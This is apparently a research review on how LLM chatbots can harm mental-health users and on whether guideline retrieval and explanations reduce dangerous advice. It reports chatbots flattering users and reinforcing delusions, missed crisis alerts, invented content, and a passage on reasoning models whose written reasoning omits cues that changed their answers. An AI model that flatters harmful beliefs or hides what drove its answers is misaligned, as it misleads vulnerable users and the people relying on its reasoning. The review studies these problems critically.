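Most of this evidence concerns what chatbots write, and much less is known about how their replies affect people. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles. Of the 29 empirical studies of chatbots as mental-health support, 18 tested replies to set cases or questions, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Six of the seven articles on delusions and psychosis were theoretical, and the other tested models on simulated users.

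Diel and colleagues found no research on whether sycophancy changes users' symptoms. They also say nobody knows how often or how badly inaccurate psychiatric information harms people. Some users may ignore a bad reply. The review therefore doesn't support ranking either sycophancy or hallucination as the greater danger. It left out studies that focused on benefits, and its searches ended in November 2025, before the chat-log study appeared.

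It is also uncertain whether chatbot use leads to mental health problems or results from them. In a study of 3,843 adolescents that the review cites, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The same uncertainty applies to delusions, since someone becoming psychotic may spend more time with a chatbot because of the illness.

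Individual cases suggest the harm can be severe. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling collected by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They also cite press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. None of these counts shows how common such harm is. Chung and colleagues (2026), who reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm, call for formal safety monitoring to find out whether the reports match real clinical patterns.

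### How far the safeguards can adapt

Supporters of retrieval can answer that a trigger, like the one in Sword Health's system, could fetch crisis guidance even if the user hasn't asked for it. Ni and colleagues recommend a similar step, which could have fixed many of the 59 crisis replies that left something out.

Crisis alerts have to appear when users need them. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports on an independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. The tool's crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, including when users described specific plans for self-harm.

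A trigger is less effective against a delusion. A man who writes that his neighbours have moved his bins again may be delusional or just annoyed. One study in Diel and colleagues' review found that models were especially likely to reinforce delusions that simulated users expressed indirectly. Even if the software recognises the danger and retrieves advice to acknowledge the man's fear without confirming his belief, the model still has to follow that advice in every later reply.

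Supporters of error checking can answer that a model judge could also check for omissions. In the lithium example, it could look for warnings about mania and about stopping suddenly. A judge would also be more useful against delusions than the trigger is, because it can look for agreement. It could check whether the reply treats an unproven belief as fact, or whether it offers any other explanation. The judging method in *DelusionEval* is similar, and it agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time. That is good enough to compare models, but a chatbot that relied on it would miss some dangerous replies and interrupt some harmless ones.

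Correcting one bad reply can improve the rest of a conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale for concerning behaviour and replaced it with a calmer version. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The difference lasted for the five turns they measured but averaged only about 0.4 points, so a single correction is unlikely to be enough. This method would also miss a slow drift in which no reply reaches 7.

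Corrections can have side effects too. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic might reduce openly harmful replies but increase emotional dependence. A checker that looks only for delusions could approve a reply that deepens that dependence.

### What would settle the dispute

Evidence is missing on how often each kind of harm occurs in real use. Diel and colleagues report an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. The estimate covers the users' condition but not whether the chatbot helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

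To measure harm, researchers could follow a random sample of consenting users for several months. Clinicians would label false statements, omissions and agreement with harmful beliefs in the conversations, without knowing what happened to the users afterwards. The researchers could then compare people who received each kind of reply with similar people who didn't. The sample would have to be very large, because if serious harm followed one conversation in 10,000, 30,000 conversations would contain only about three cases.

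A cheaper design would start with patients in hospital after a suicide attempt or a first episode of psychosis. Researchers could ask for their chat logs and compare them with logs from people who had similar symptoms and used chatbots as much, but didn't reach a crisis. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if omissions and agreement were more common in the patients' logs while false statements were equally common in both sets.

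## Whether retrieval removes dangerous advice

Retrieval should stop a chatbot from telling a patient on lithium that ibuprofen is safe, though nobody expects it to stop one from flattering a delusion. A higher average score doesn't guarantee that it prevents dangerous drug advice. If a guideline turned 60 out of 100 answers from acceptable to excellent but left two dangerous answers unchanged, the average would rise and two patients would still be at risk. A few studies of drug treatment in psychiatry have counted good and bad choices separately. They agree that guidelines improve the typical answer but disagree about whether they improve the worst ones.

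### The bipolar-depression experiment

Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, generated descriptions of 50 fictional patients with bipolar disorder who were depressed. They based the treatments on patterns in the health records of two academic medical centres. Each description gave the patient's age, gender, race, other illnesses, and current and past drugs. Three specialists, each with more than 20 years' practice in mood disorders, ranked the five best drugs to try next for each patient and named the five worst.

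GPT-4 Turbo then recommended five drugs for each patient, in order. In one version, the prompt included an excerpt from the US Veterans Administration's 2023 guideline on bipolar disorder. This was retrieval under ideal conditions, because the right document was always in the prompt and there was no search step. The researchers ran each case 20 times per version, changing only the patient's gender and race. They also gave up to 20 of the cases to each of 27 clinicians who treat bipolar disorder, mostly psychiatrists and psychiatric nurse practitioners.

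| | Model with guideline | Model without guideline | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' preferred drug came first | 50.8% | 23.4% | 23% |
| Preferred drug in the top three | 84.4% | 72.4% | 49% |
| Preferred drug in the top five | 94.9% | 90.6% | 58% |
| At least one poor or contraindicated drug in the five | 12.0% | 10.8% | 22–24% |

The guideline more than doubled the share of runs in which the model ranked the preferred drug first. Much of this gain came from better ordering, since the unaided model already included the preferred drug among its five choices 90.6% of the time. The guideline didn't reduce poor choices, which were slightly more common with it, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4).

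The guided model did better in one respect, as it never suggested two poor drugs in the same run, while the unaided model did so in 32 of its 1,000 runs, each of which produced five suggestions. Counting drugs instead of runs, the unaided model made 140 poor suggestions out of 5,000 (2.8%) and the guided model made 120 (2.4%).

The 1,000 runs also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would. The researchers used the setting that makes the model's output least random, so the 20 runs for each patient were probably much alike. All 120 bad runs could have come from six patients for whom the model chose a poor drug every time. The two versions differ by only 12 runs, fewer than the 20 for a single patient, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

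Perlis and colleagues nevertheless write that adding knowledge to the prompt makes contraindicated recommendations less likely. They compare their results with their earlier study, in which GPT-4 chose antidepressants without a guideline and included at least one poor option in 48% of cases. But that study used different patients with a different illness. On the bipolar cases, the model's rate was 10.8% even without the guideline, so the guideline did not cause the drop from 48% to 10.8%.

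### Experts who disagree about the right drug

The three specialists agreed little more than would be expected by chance, with pairwise kappas from 0.10 to 0.22. The drug counted as correct for each patient was the one they ranked best on average, even though they would often have prescribed different drugs. So although the guided model missed that drug in 49.2% of runs, many of those patients may still have received a reasonable suggestion.

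The same problem affects the count of dangerous answers. A drug counted as poor if any one of the three experts listed it, so some of the 12.0% may be drugs that the other two would prescribe and that the guideline could even recommend. Others may be real contraindications that could injure someone. The published figures don't separate the two, so we can't tell how many of the poor choices were dangerous.

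A follow-up study gives further reason to doubt the first-choice measure. In *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression*, Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, a summary of treatment guidelines and 20 cases of depression that had resisted earlier treatment. Two experts ranked the drugs for each case. The model's first choice matched theirs in 35.6% of 320 runs, compared with 6.4% for another group of expert psychopharmacologists. If specialists so rarely match other specialists' first choice, a low match rate is weak evidence about safety.

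None of the 320 runs included a poor or contraindicated drug, compared with 12.0% in the bipolar study. But the runs covered only 20 patients, 16 times each. If the model gave much the same answer each time, finding no such drug for any of the 20 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The study's abstract also compares the model with clinicians, not with the same model without the guideline summary, so the result can't be attributed to the guideline.

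### A larger drop in serious errors

*A Chatbot for the Management of Bipolar Disorder* reports another test, in which retrieval had a clear benefit. The system searches the whole 2018 bipolar guideline from the Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT). Six psychiatrists who knew the guideline well wrote their own questions about 21 fictional cases. For each question, they rated two answers from Llama 3.3 70B, one with retrieval and one without, and didn't know which was which.

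| Rating of 126 answers | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the guideline | 63.5% | 19.0% |
| Minor deviation or omission | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| Major deviation | 7.9% | 38.1% |

With retrieval, the number of answers with major deviations fell from 48 to 10, and the drop held for all six raters. This is the best evidence that retrieval can remove bad answers as well as improve mediocre ones.

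The contrast with the GPT-4 Turbo experiment comes partly from how the answers were judged. The psychiatrists were supposed to assess only consistency with the guideline, which gave an advantage to the system that could retrieve it. A major deviation from the guideline also isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, recommending a third-line drug instead of a first-line one may do the patient no harm. Retrieval also had more to correct, because 38.1% of the unaided model's answers were seriously off, than it did in a model that made a poor choice 10.8% of the time. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar at Wysa, where retrieved examples helped weak models most and added false alarms in some of the stronger ones.

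Retrieval made the answer less correct in 16 of the 126 comparisons. In one case, the patient had bipolar depression with an anxiety disorder. The guideline's section on anxiety lists a combination of olanzapine and fluoxetine, but its table for depression ranks the combination as second-line, and the system with retrieval sometimes omitted it. None of that system's six answers for this patient was fully correct, while two of the unaided model's answers were. The raters also differed in strictness, even with a written guideline. One accepted 8 of the retrieval system's 21 answers as fully correct, and another accepted 18.

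### What current models get wrong without help

GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 are now old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes for retrieval to fix. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 replies about psychiatric treatment from 41 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all without retrieval. The researchers described 19 cases in the voice of a clinician, a relative or the patient. They set no answer key because experts disagree so much. Instead, they had 29 of the models also rate long lists of treatments as first choices for the same cases, from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (excellent).

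When the question was open, such as "What would you recommend for me?", models rarely suggested treatments they rated badly. Across all cases, only eight of the 239 options that appeared in at least 5% of replies had a negative average rating. When the question named a type of treatment, such as medication or procedures, 136 of 777 options had a negative average rating.

Most of the eight had a legitimate place later in treatment. Models recommended lorazepam and two similar sedatives in 19% to 30% of the relevant replies about generalised anxiety, though they rated these drugs slightly negatively as first choices. Of the 541 replies that mentioned one of them, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said it wasn't a first-line treatment. The two exceptions came from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models.

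In the earlier experiments, the model's answers were bare lists of five drugs, without conditions such as "only for two weeks, while the antidepressant takes effect". In an ordinary answer, the model might have attached sensible conditions to some of the drugs that Perlis and colleagues counted as poor choices.

The audit doesn't establish that current models are safe without retrieval. A model that is wrong about a drug will probably both recommend it and rate it highly. Most of the cases also gave no treatment history, so they couldn't reveal a mistake like combining lithium with ibuprofen. *PsychBench* (2025), which tested older models on psychiatric patients' records, found that they did combine drugs wrongly, gave too little weight to side effects and overlooked what the patient had already tried. A guideline can help with the first two errors, but it can't supply the patient's history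 or stop a model from overlooking it.

Models also give some bad answers when they don't lack the relevant knowledge. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. In response to an open question, the models recommended it in 92% of replies to clinicians but only 18% of replies to patients. The figure for patients was 79% when they asked specifically about medication. Since the models mostly omitted information they could already provide when patients asked an open question, retrieving a passage about the drug would do little to help unless it also changed what the models tell patients.

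### Retrieving only when it seems useful

Extra text in the prompt can also introduce faults. *When Retrieval Helps* compares three policies for answering mental-health questions: never retrieving, always retrieving, and retrieving selectively. All three used the same version of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google that the researchers had fine-tuned on counselling questions and answers. For retrieval, a keyword search selected the three best-matching passages from 40 public documents on coping techniques, explanations of common conditions, and safety.

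Under the selective policy, the model normally writes a draft without retrieval. It then rates the question and draft from 1 to 5 on the need for explanation (i), the need for coping advice (c) and the need for more specific content (s). The software searches the collection if any part of this rule is true:

r = 1, or max(i, c) ≥ 4, or (i + c + s) / 3 ≥ 3.25

The value of r is 1 if fixed patterns detect a safety-sensitive subject, such as self-harm, abuse or an unsafe request about medication. The software then skips the ratings and searches the safety documents. Otherwise, ratings of 3, 3 and 3 leave the draft unchanged, while ratings of 3, 3 and 4 average 3.33 and trigger a search.

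A language model scored the replies to 100 real patients' questions. The researchers then tried 120 questions that experts had written to provoke six kinds of failure. The failure counts here are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Overall quality (out of 5) | Specificity (out of 5) | Replies flagged for medical advice | Failures on 120 provoking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retrieval | 4.39 | 3.99 | 4% | 0 |
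| Further trained, no retrieval | 4.15 | 3.92 | 0% | 3 |
| Further trained, always retrieving | 4.12 | 3.97 | 1% | 11 |
| Further trained, selective | 4.17 | 3.96 | 0% | 3 |

The quality scores of the three policies differ by at most 0.05 points, which is too little to matter to a patient. The number of failures differs more, but the gap is only eight replies. Six of those eight were answers to therapy questions, where failures rose from 2 in 20 to 8 in 20 when the system always retrieved. The researchers think the retrieved passages pushed replies towards overly directive, clinical advice. That is plausible, but with 20 questions the difference could be chance.

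No system failed on the medication questions, with or without retrieval, so the experiment couldn't show whether retrieval removes dangerous drug advice. The further training seems to have caused the three failures that remained without retrieval, because the original model had no failures of any kind.

Selective retrieval was almost certain to match the closed-book result because it searched for only 9 of the 120 questions and left the other 111 answers unchanged. When the researchers lowered the threshold for the average rating to 2.25, it searched for 43% of the questions and failures rose from three to five. In a small expert audit, reviewers raised safety concerns about 9 replies without retrieval, 10 with selective retrieval and 12 with constant retrieval, although they most often preferred the selective replies overall. These results are a reason not to add passages to every reply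 about grief or stress, but they are weak evidence for this particular rule for deciding when to search.

The rule may also fail where retrieval would be most useful. Suppose a patient on lithium asks about a headache, and the draft tells him that ibuprofen is safe and that he should take it with food. His question may not match the pattern for unsafe medication requests, and the model may well rate the draft as needing nothing because it is specific and practical. None of the three ratings measures whether the draft is true, so a confident error could reach the patient without a search.

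### Four models with the same passages

Different models can also use the same passages very differently. Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal (2026), in *Reasoning Over Recall*, connected four small models to a collection of counselling dialogues and gave them 50 prompts. Two were general-purpose, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-Mini, and two were older models with special training in mental health.

Phi-3-Mini failed the safety check on two of its 50 replies (4%). One user had written only that they felt worried and noticed continuous criticism. Phi-3-Mini's reply contained an invented quotation of that criticism, "You're not handling things well", followed by a label for a therapist's response. The label resembles those in counselling transcripts, so the retrieved dialogues may have prompted the invention. The specialised models passed every safety check but tended to give stock advice, such as breathing exercises,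 instead of using the retrieved passages.

Qwen2.5-3B judged this comparison and also came first in it, with 3.72 out of 5 for empathy and a perfect safety record. Three student annotators ranked the models in the same order for empathy, which makes that ranking more believable. They didn't rate safety, so the safety scores come only from a small model that was grading its own replies as well as the others'. The results show that models can still invent content when given retrieved text, but Al Kafi and colleagues didn't run the models without retrieval, so the study can't show whether retrieval makes invention rarer.

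### How the lithium answer can go wrong

Suppose a patient writes, "I'm on lithium. Can I take Advil for a headache?" Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, so the same warning applies. Errors can occur at six points between the question and the reply.

The collection may not contain the warning. The dialogues that Al Kafi and colleagues used offer supportive conversation rather than prescribing rules, so a search could return three supportive replies about headaches. If the model follows an instruction to use only the retrieved passages, it will then reply that it found no guidance, which is unhelpful but fairly safe, provided it also sends the patient to a pharmacist. If it instead relies on its training, it may get the answer right or wrong, and retrieval will have made no difference.

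A search can miss the warning even if it is in the collection. NICE's wording includes neither "Advil" nor "ibuprofen", so a keyword search has little to separate the passage about painkillers from all the others on lithium, including those about blood tests, thirst and pregnancy. Search by meaning should do better, and so should a collection that includes brand names. *Medication counseling for OTC drugs using customized ChatGPT-4* reports that package inserts for 22 over-the-counter drugs significantly improved answers to questions with brand names, but only 56.1% of all the answers met the study's three criteria of accuracy, relevance and reliability.

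In the CANMAT test, six of the ten answers with major deviations seem to have come from inadequate retrieved passages. Two of those six concerned a teenager with mania. The guideline has a section on young people, but the search often didn't connect a numerical age with words such as "youth" or "adolescent", and the model then recommended treatment for adults. A reader would see a genuine passage from a respected guideline and might not notice that it was for the wrong age group.

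The search may also find an outdated version of a rule. The lithium warning is well established, so an old copy would probably do little harm here, but other rules change. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on hepatitis B a few days after the World Health Organization had replaced its 2015 guideline. One fictional patient had 3,000 units of virus per millilitre of blood and a raised liver enzyme. The threshold for treating him had dropped from 20,000 units to 2,000. Without the new document, GPT-4 mostly followed the old rules. Seven physicians judged its answers on five cases, and agreement with the new guideline rose from 51% without the document to 91% with it.

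Retrieval succeeded here, but a collection that still contained the 2015 guideline would have supported the outdated answer with an official citation. Updating the collection also doesn't help when current guidelines disagree. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* describes 30 fictional cases in which American advice on brain and spine imaging conflicts with another country's. A system that retrieves both guidelines needs the patient's location to choose between them.

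Sources can also differ in authority. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a system that combines FDA data on psychiatric drugs with patients' accounts from Reddit and WebMD, and records the source of each piece of information. A Reddit post saying "I've taken Advil with my lithium for years and I'm fine" could match a patient's wording more closely than any NICE guidance, so a system that didn't track sources might favour the post.

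The model may fail to use the right passage even when it is in the prompt, as the specialised models did when they suggested breathing exercises. If many ordinary documents in its training data describe ibuprofen as a safe treatment for headaches, it might repeat that claim.

The model may also misapply the passage. NICE's advice to take these painkillers regularly is meant for people with a prescription and monitoring, but a model could repeat it almost word for word to someone who bought the tablets in a supermarket and has no monitoring: "If you take Advil, take it regularly rather than now and then." Following that advice would be more dangerous for that person than taking a single dose.

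Finally, the reply may cite a page that doesn't support it. "An occasional Advil is fine" could link to the NHS page on lithium, which tells patients to check with a doctor first. A patient who trusts the link without opening it would be worse off than with no link. Software that compares claims with their sources has a good chance of catching this error. It would be less likely to catch "take it regularly", because a passage in the guideline appears to support that claim. In Lewis and colleagues' test, some answers were unsafe even though source support was nearly perfect.

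Small failure rates add up across these steps. If each of the six succeeded 98% of the time and the failures were unrelated, at least one would fail for about 11% of questions. Many of those failures would be harmless, because the model often answers correctly without retrieval. But on rare, dangerous questions, the benefit of retrieval depends on the weakest step. A test that puts the correct guideline directly into the prompt skips most of these steps.

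### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would give the same current model the same questions with and without retrieval, and count dangerous answers as the main result. Beforehand, a panel would define "dangerous" to include only errors that nearly all specialists recognise, such as starting valproate in a pregnant woman with bipolar disorder or telling someone on lithium to use ibuprofen freely. Disagreements about the best next antidepressant would not count. The graders wouldn't know which answers had used retrieval, and they would distinguish advice to take ibuprofen "only if your doctor monitors your lithium" from an unconditional recommendation.

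The test would need many different patients, because repeating 50 cases 20 times adds little information about rare errors. If 2% of the unaided model's answers were dangerous and retrieval halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking both versions about the same patients could reduce that number somewhat.

Researchers could also deliberately remove the lithium warning from the collection, replace a guideline with its previous edition, change "ibuprofen" to "Advil" or add a reassuring forum post, and count the dangerous answers after each change. If dangerous answers became common after one missing or outdated document, a clinic would have to take great care to keep its collection complete and up to date. If the model usually declined to answer or gave the right warning anyway, an imperfect collection would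 be much less worrying.

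## Whether explanations are accurate and help people reject wrong advice

Explanations are meant to help people notice dangerous suggestions that remain in a reply despite retrieval. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: plausibility, faithfulness, and utility, which is how much the explanation helps people reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. An explanation can have one of these without the others. For example, a psychiatrist may find a model's reasons for recommending a drug convincing even if they had no influence on the recommendation. Even faithful reasons may not help her see that the drug is wrong.

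### Deleting words to test an explanation

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can delete the words it highlights and run the model again. If the model relied on those words, its output should change. They commonly calculate two scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the highlighted words, and f is the model's output. Comprehensiveness is how much the output drops when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the output drops when only the highlighted words remain, so closer to zero is better.

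Take the earlier message from the patient who was saying goodbye on Friday. Its risk score was 0.90 in full, 0.30 without "goodbye", 0.40 without "hopeless" and 0.10 without either, and no other word mattered. Three possible explanations would do very differently:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "Hopeless" and "goodbye" | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 |
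| "Goodbye" | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| "Friday" | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

The test shows that "Friday" had no effect on the score, although a nurse might well take it as a sign of a plan.

Deletion tests can mislead too. If a patient writes "I want to die" twice, deleting one instance may change nothing, even though the model would have reacted to either one alone. SHAP also works by removing words, so the tests are biased towards it. Both SHAP and the tests leave broken text, which may itself change the model's output.

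### Comparisons from education and finance

In education, *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with language models' own choices of evidence. The models scored teachers' feedback to pupils on a scale from 1 to 7, using transcripts of primary-school maths lessons. The researchers trained eight smaller models for this task and used SHAP to rank sentences by their influence on the scores. They also prompted nine general-purpose language models to score the transcripts and list the ten most influential sentences. They then deleted each model's top ten sentences one by one and had the same model score the transcript again.

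Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful, but their published averages are close. Deleting all ten sentences lowered the score by an average of 0.18 points for the models with SHAP and 0.17 for the language models that chose their own sentences. One of those language models, Qwen 3 235B, had the largest drop, 0.39 points. For Mistral Small, the drop was only 0.03, barely more than the 0.02 from deleting random sentences. The value of a language model's account of its own evidence therefore varies by model, from fairly informative to almost worthless.

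Other results favour SHAP more clearly. The specially trained models gave most transcripts similar scores, so a drop of 0.18 points is more meaningful for them. Deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked highest for one of these models also often sharply changed a language model's score. However, the best of the specially trained models was off by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every transcript the same middling score. Explanations of models that have learned so little may not be a good guide to explanations of better ones.

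A finance study found that some models described their own behaviour no better than chance. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial workers' licences. They asked each model whether a given feature, such as a company's debts, had a positive, negative or neutral effect on the prediction, and why. They then compared the answers with the effect's direction according to SHAP. Agreement ranged from 29.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 57.2% for Gemma 2 9B, while guessing would give about 33%.

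AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the features' names, not on how they used the features. Because textbooks link insomnia to depression, a mental-health model might likewise answer that insomnia raises its estimate of depression, even if it doesn't. But the researchers asked only about each feature in general, not about particular decisions. They also estimated the SHAP values from just four random orders of the features per case.

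### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Deletion tests work better for a risk score than for a page of reasoning. To test written reasoning, researchers often add a cue to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment by James Chua and Owain Evans, one cue was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was D. When such a cue changed DeepSeek R1's answer, the model's reasoning described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports lower rates with a different set of cues, 39% for DeepSeek R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates may not hold for newer models.

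In a clinic, the cue could be a consultant's suspicion of borderline personality disorder, noted in a referral letter. If the note leads the model to give the same diagnosis, but its explanation mentions only the patient's symptoms, a psychiatrist may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

Users often don't see a model's original reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary instead. Many people still assume that the text they see describes how the model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked about its explanations. Nine thought the explanations described, at least partly, how ChatGPT reached its answers. Three others, who all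 knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this idea.

None of these experiments used mental-health text. The studies of depression and suicide posts described earlier mostly compare a model's quotations with words that people marked, which tests plausibility. An exception is Shelat and colleagues' test, in which a risk model did no worse without its clinical concepts.

The suicide-risk competition could add a deletion test with little extra work. If a system labels a post "attempt" and quotes "when I tried last month", the organisers could delete those words and see whether the label changes.

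### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

A faithful explanation of a wrong answer may not lead people to reject the answer, so researchers have to test explanations on people. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each patient had depression, had already tried one drug without success, and had another condition that made some drugs unsuitable.

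Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the panel's most common rating of the chosen drug. Each clinician saw five scenarios without advice, eight with correct advice and four with wrong advice. The researchers wrote the advice but made it look like a computer prediction, with five drugs listed and the top one highlighted. In the wrong version, they replaced only the top drug with a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

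The advice came with one of four types of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- four highlighted features of the patient's history
- relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

Without advice, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. The table gives their scores with advice.

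| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Highlighted patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four types | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Correct advice didn't significantly raise clinicians' scores above their unaided level, but wrong advice significantly lowered them. Across all the advice, clinicians averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. They would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

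Participants scored lowest, at 0.262, when they received wrong advice with highlighted features. This was significantly below the unaided score of 0.357, and Jacobs and colleagues write that explanations can make overreliance worse. Showing that would require a score reliably lower than the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation, but the gap is only 0.036 and the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345). The highlighted features may have made the wrong advice more persuasive, or the difference may be due to chance.

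In the experiment, none of the explanations brought clinicians' scores with wrong advice back up to the unaided level. The clinicians didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse, as their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Greater familiarity with machine learning didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar, but accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose.

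These scores measure agreement with a panel, and specialists often disagree about the next drug, as the bipolar studies showed. The experiment also had only five patients and dates from 2019. The advice didn't come from a language model, and a list of four patient features is very different from several fluent paragraphs in favor of a drug.

### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and for the other half, the researchers had planted errors in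 three of the six cases.

Doctors given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some of the others may never have seen the errors.

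The trial shows that bad advice can mislead doctors even when they have had training and can choose whether to use it. It can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because every doctor had access to recommendations. The researchers also didn't vary the explanations, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT's reasons made the errors more convincing.

Experience also gives only partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

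The best evidence in favour of explanations also comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

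Part of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it listed several diagnoses, the first was right in 65% of cases. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning held when Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for these differences in accuracy. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded the cases where the format might have mattered most.

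The radiologists were no better at rejecting errors with step-by-step reasoning than with the plainer output. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plainer output. With the ranked list, they followed it 80.0% of the time. These figures rest on very few cases (GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 with step-by-step reasoning), and the wrong cases differed between formats. But they don't support the paper's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors.

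### People without expert knowledge

Patients usually know less than a doctor about the questions they ask, so they may judge an answer by how well it reads. Kim and colleagues tested this on 308 American adults, each of whom answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

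| What came with the answer | Participants accepted a correct answer | Participants accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. They also discouraged further questions. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if the answer appeared on its own, but only 27.6% of the time if it came with an explanation. Someone wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe with lithium might discover the mistake by asking one more question, so discouraging questions could matter as much as increasing acceptance.

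Explanations can still raise average accuracy if the chatbot is usually right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment but the chatbot was right 95% of the time, explanations would raise their accuracy from about 65% to 75%, because people would accept more of the correct answers. They would also accept slightly more of the wrong ones. The gain in accuracy is worth this for trivia, but it may not be for drug interactions, where the harm from one wrong answer can outweigh the benefit of many correct ones.

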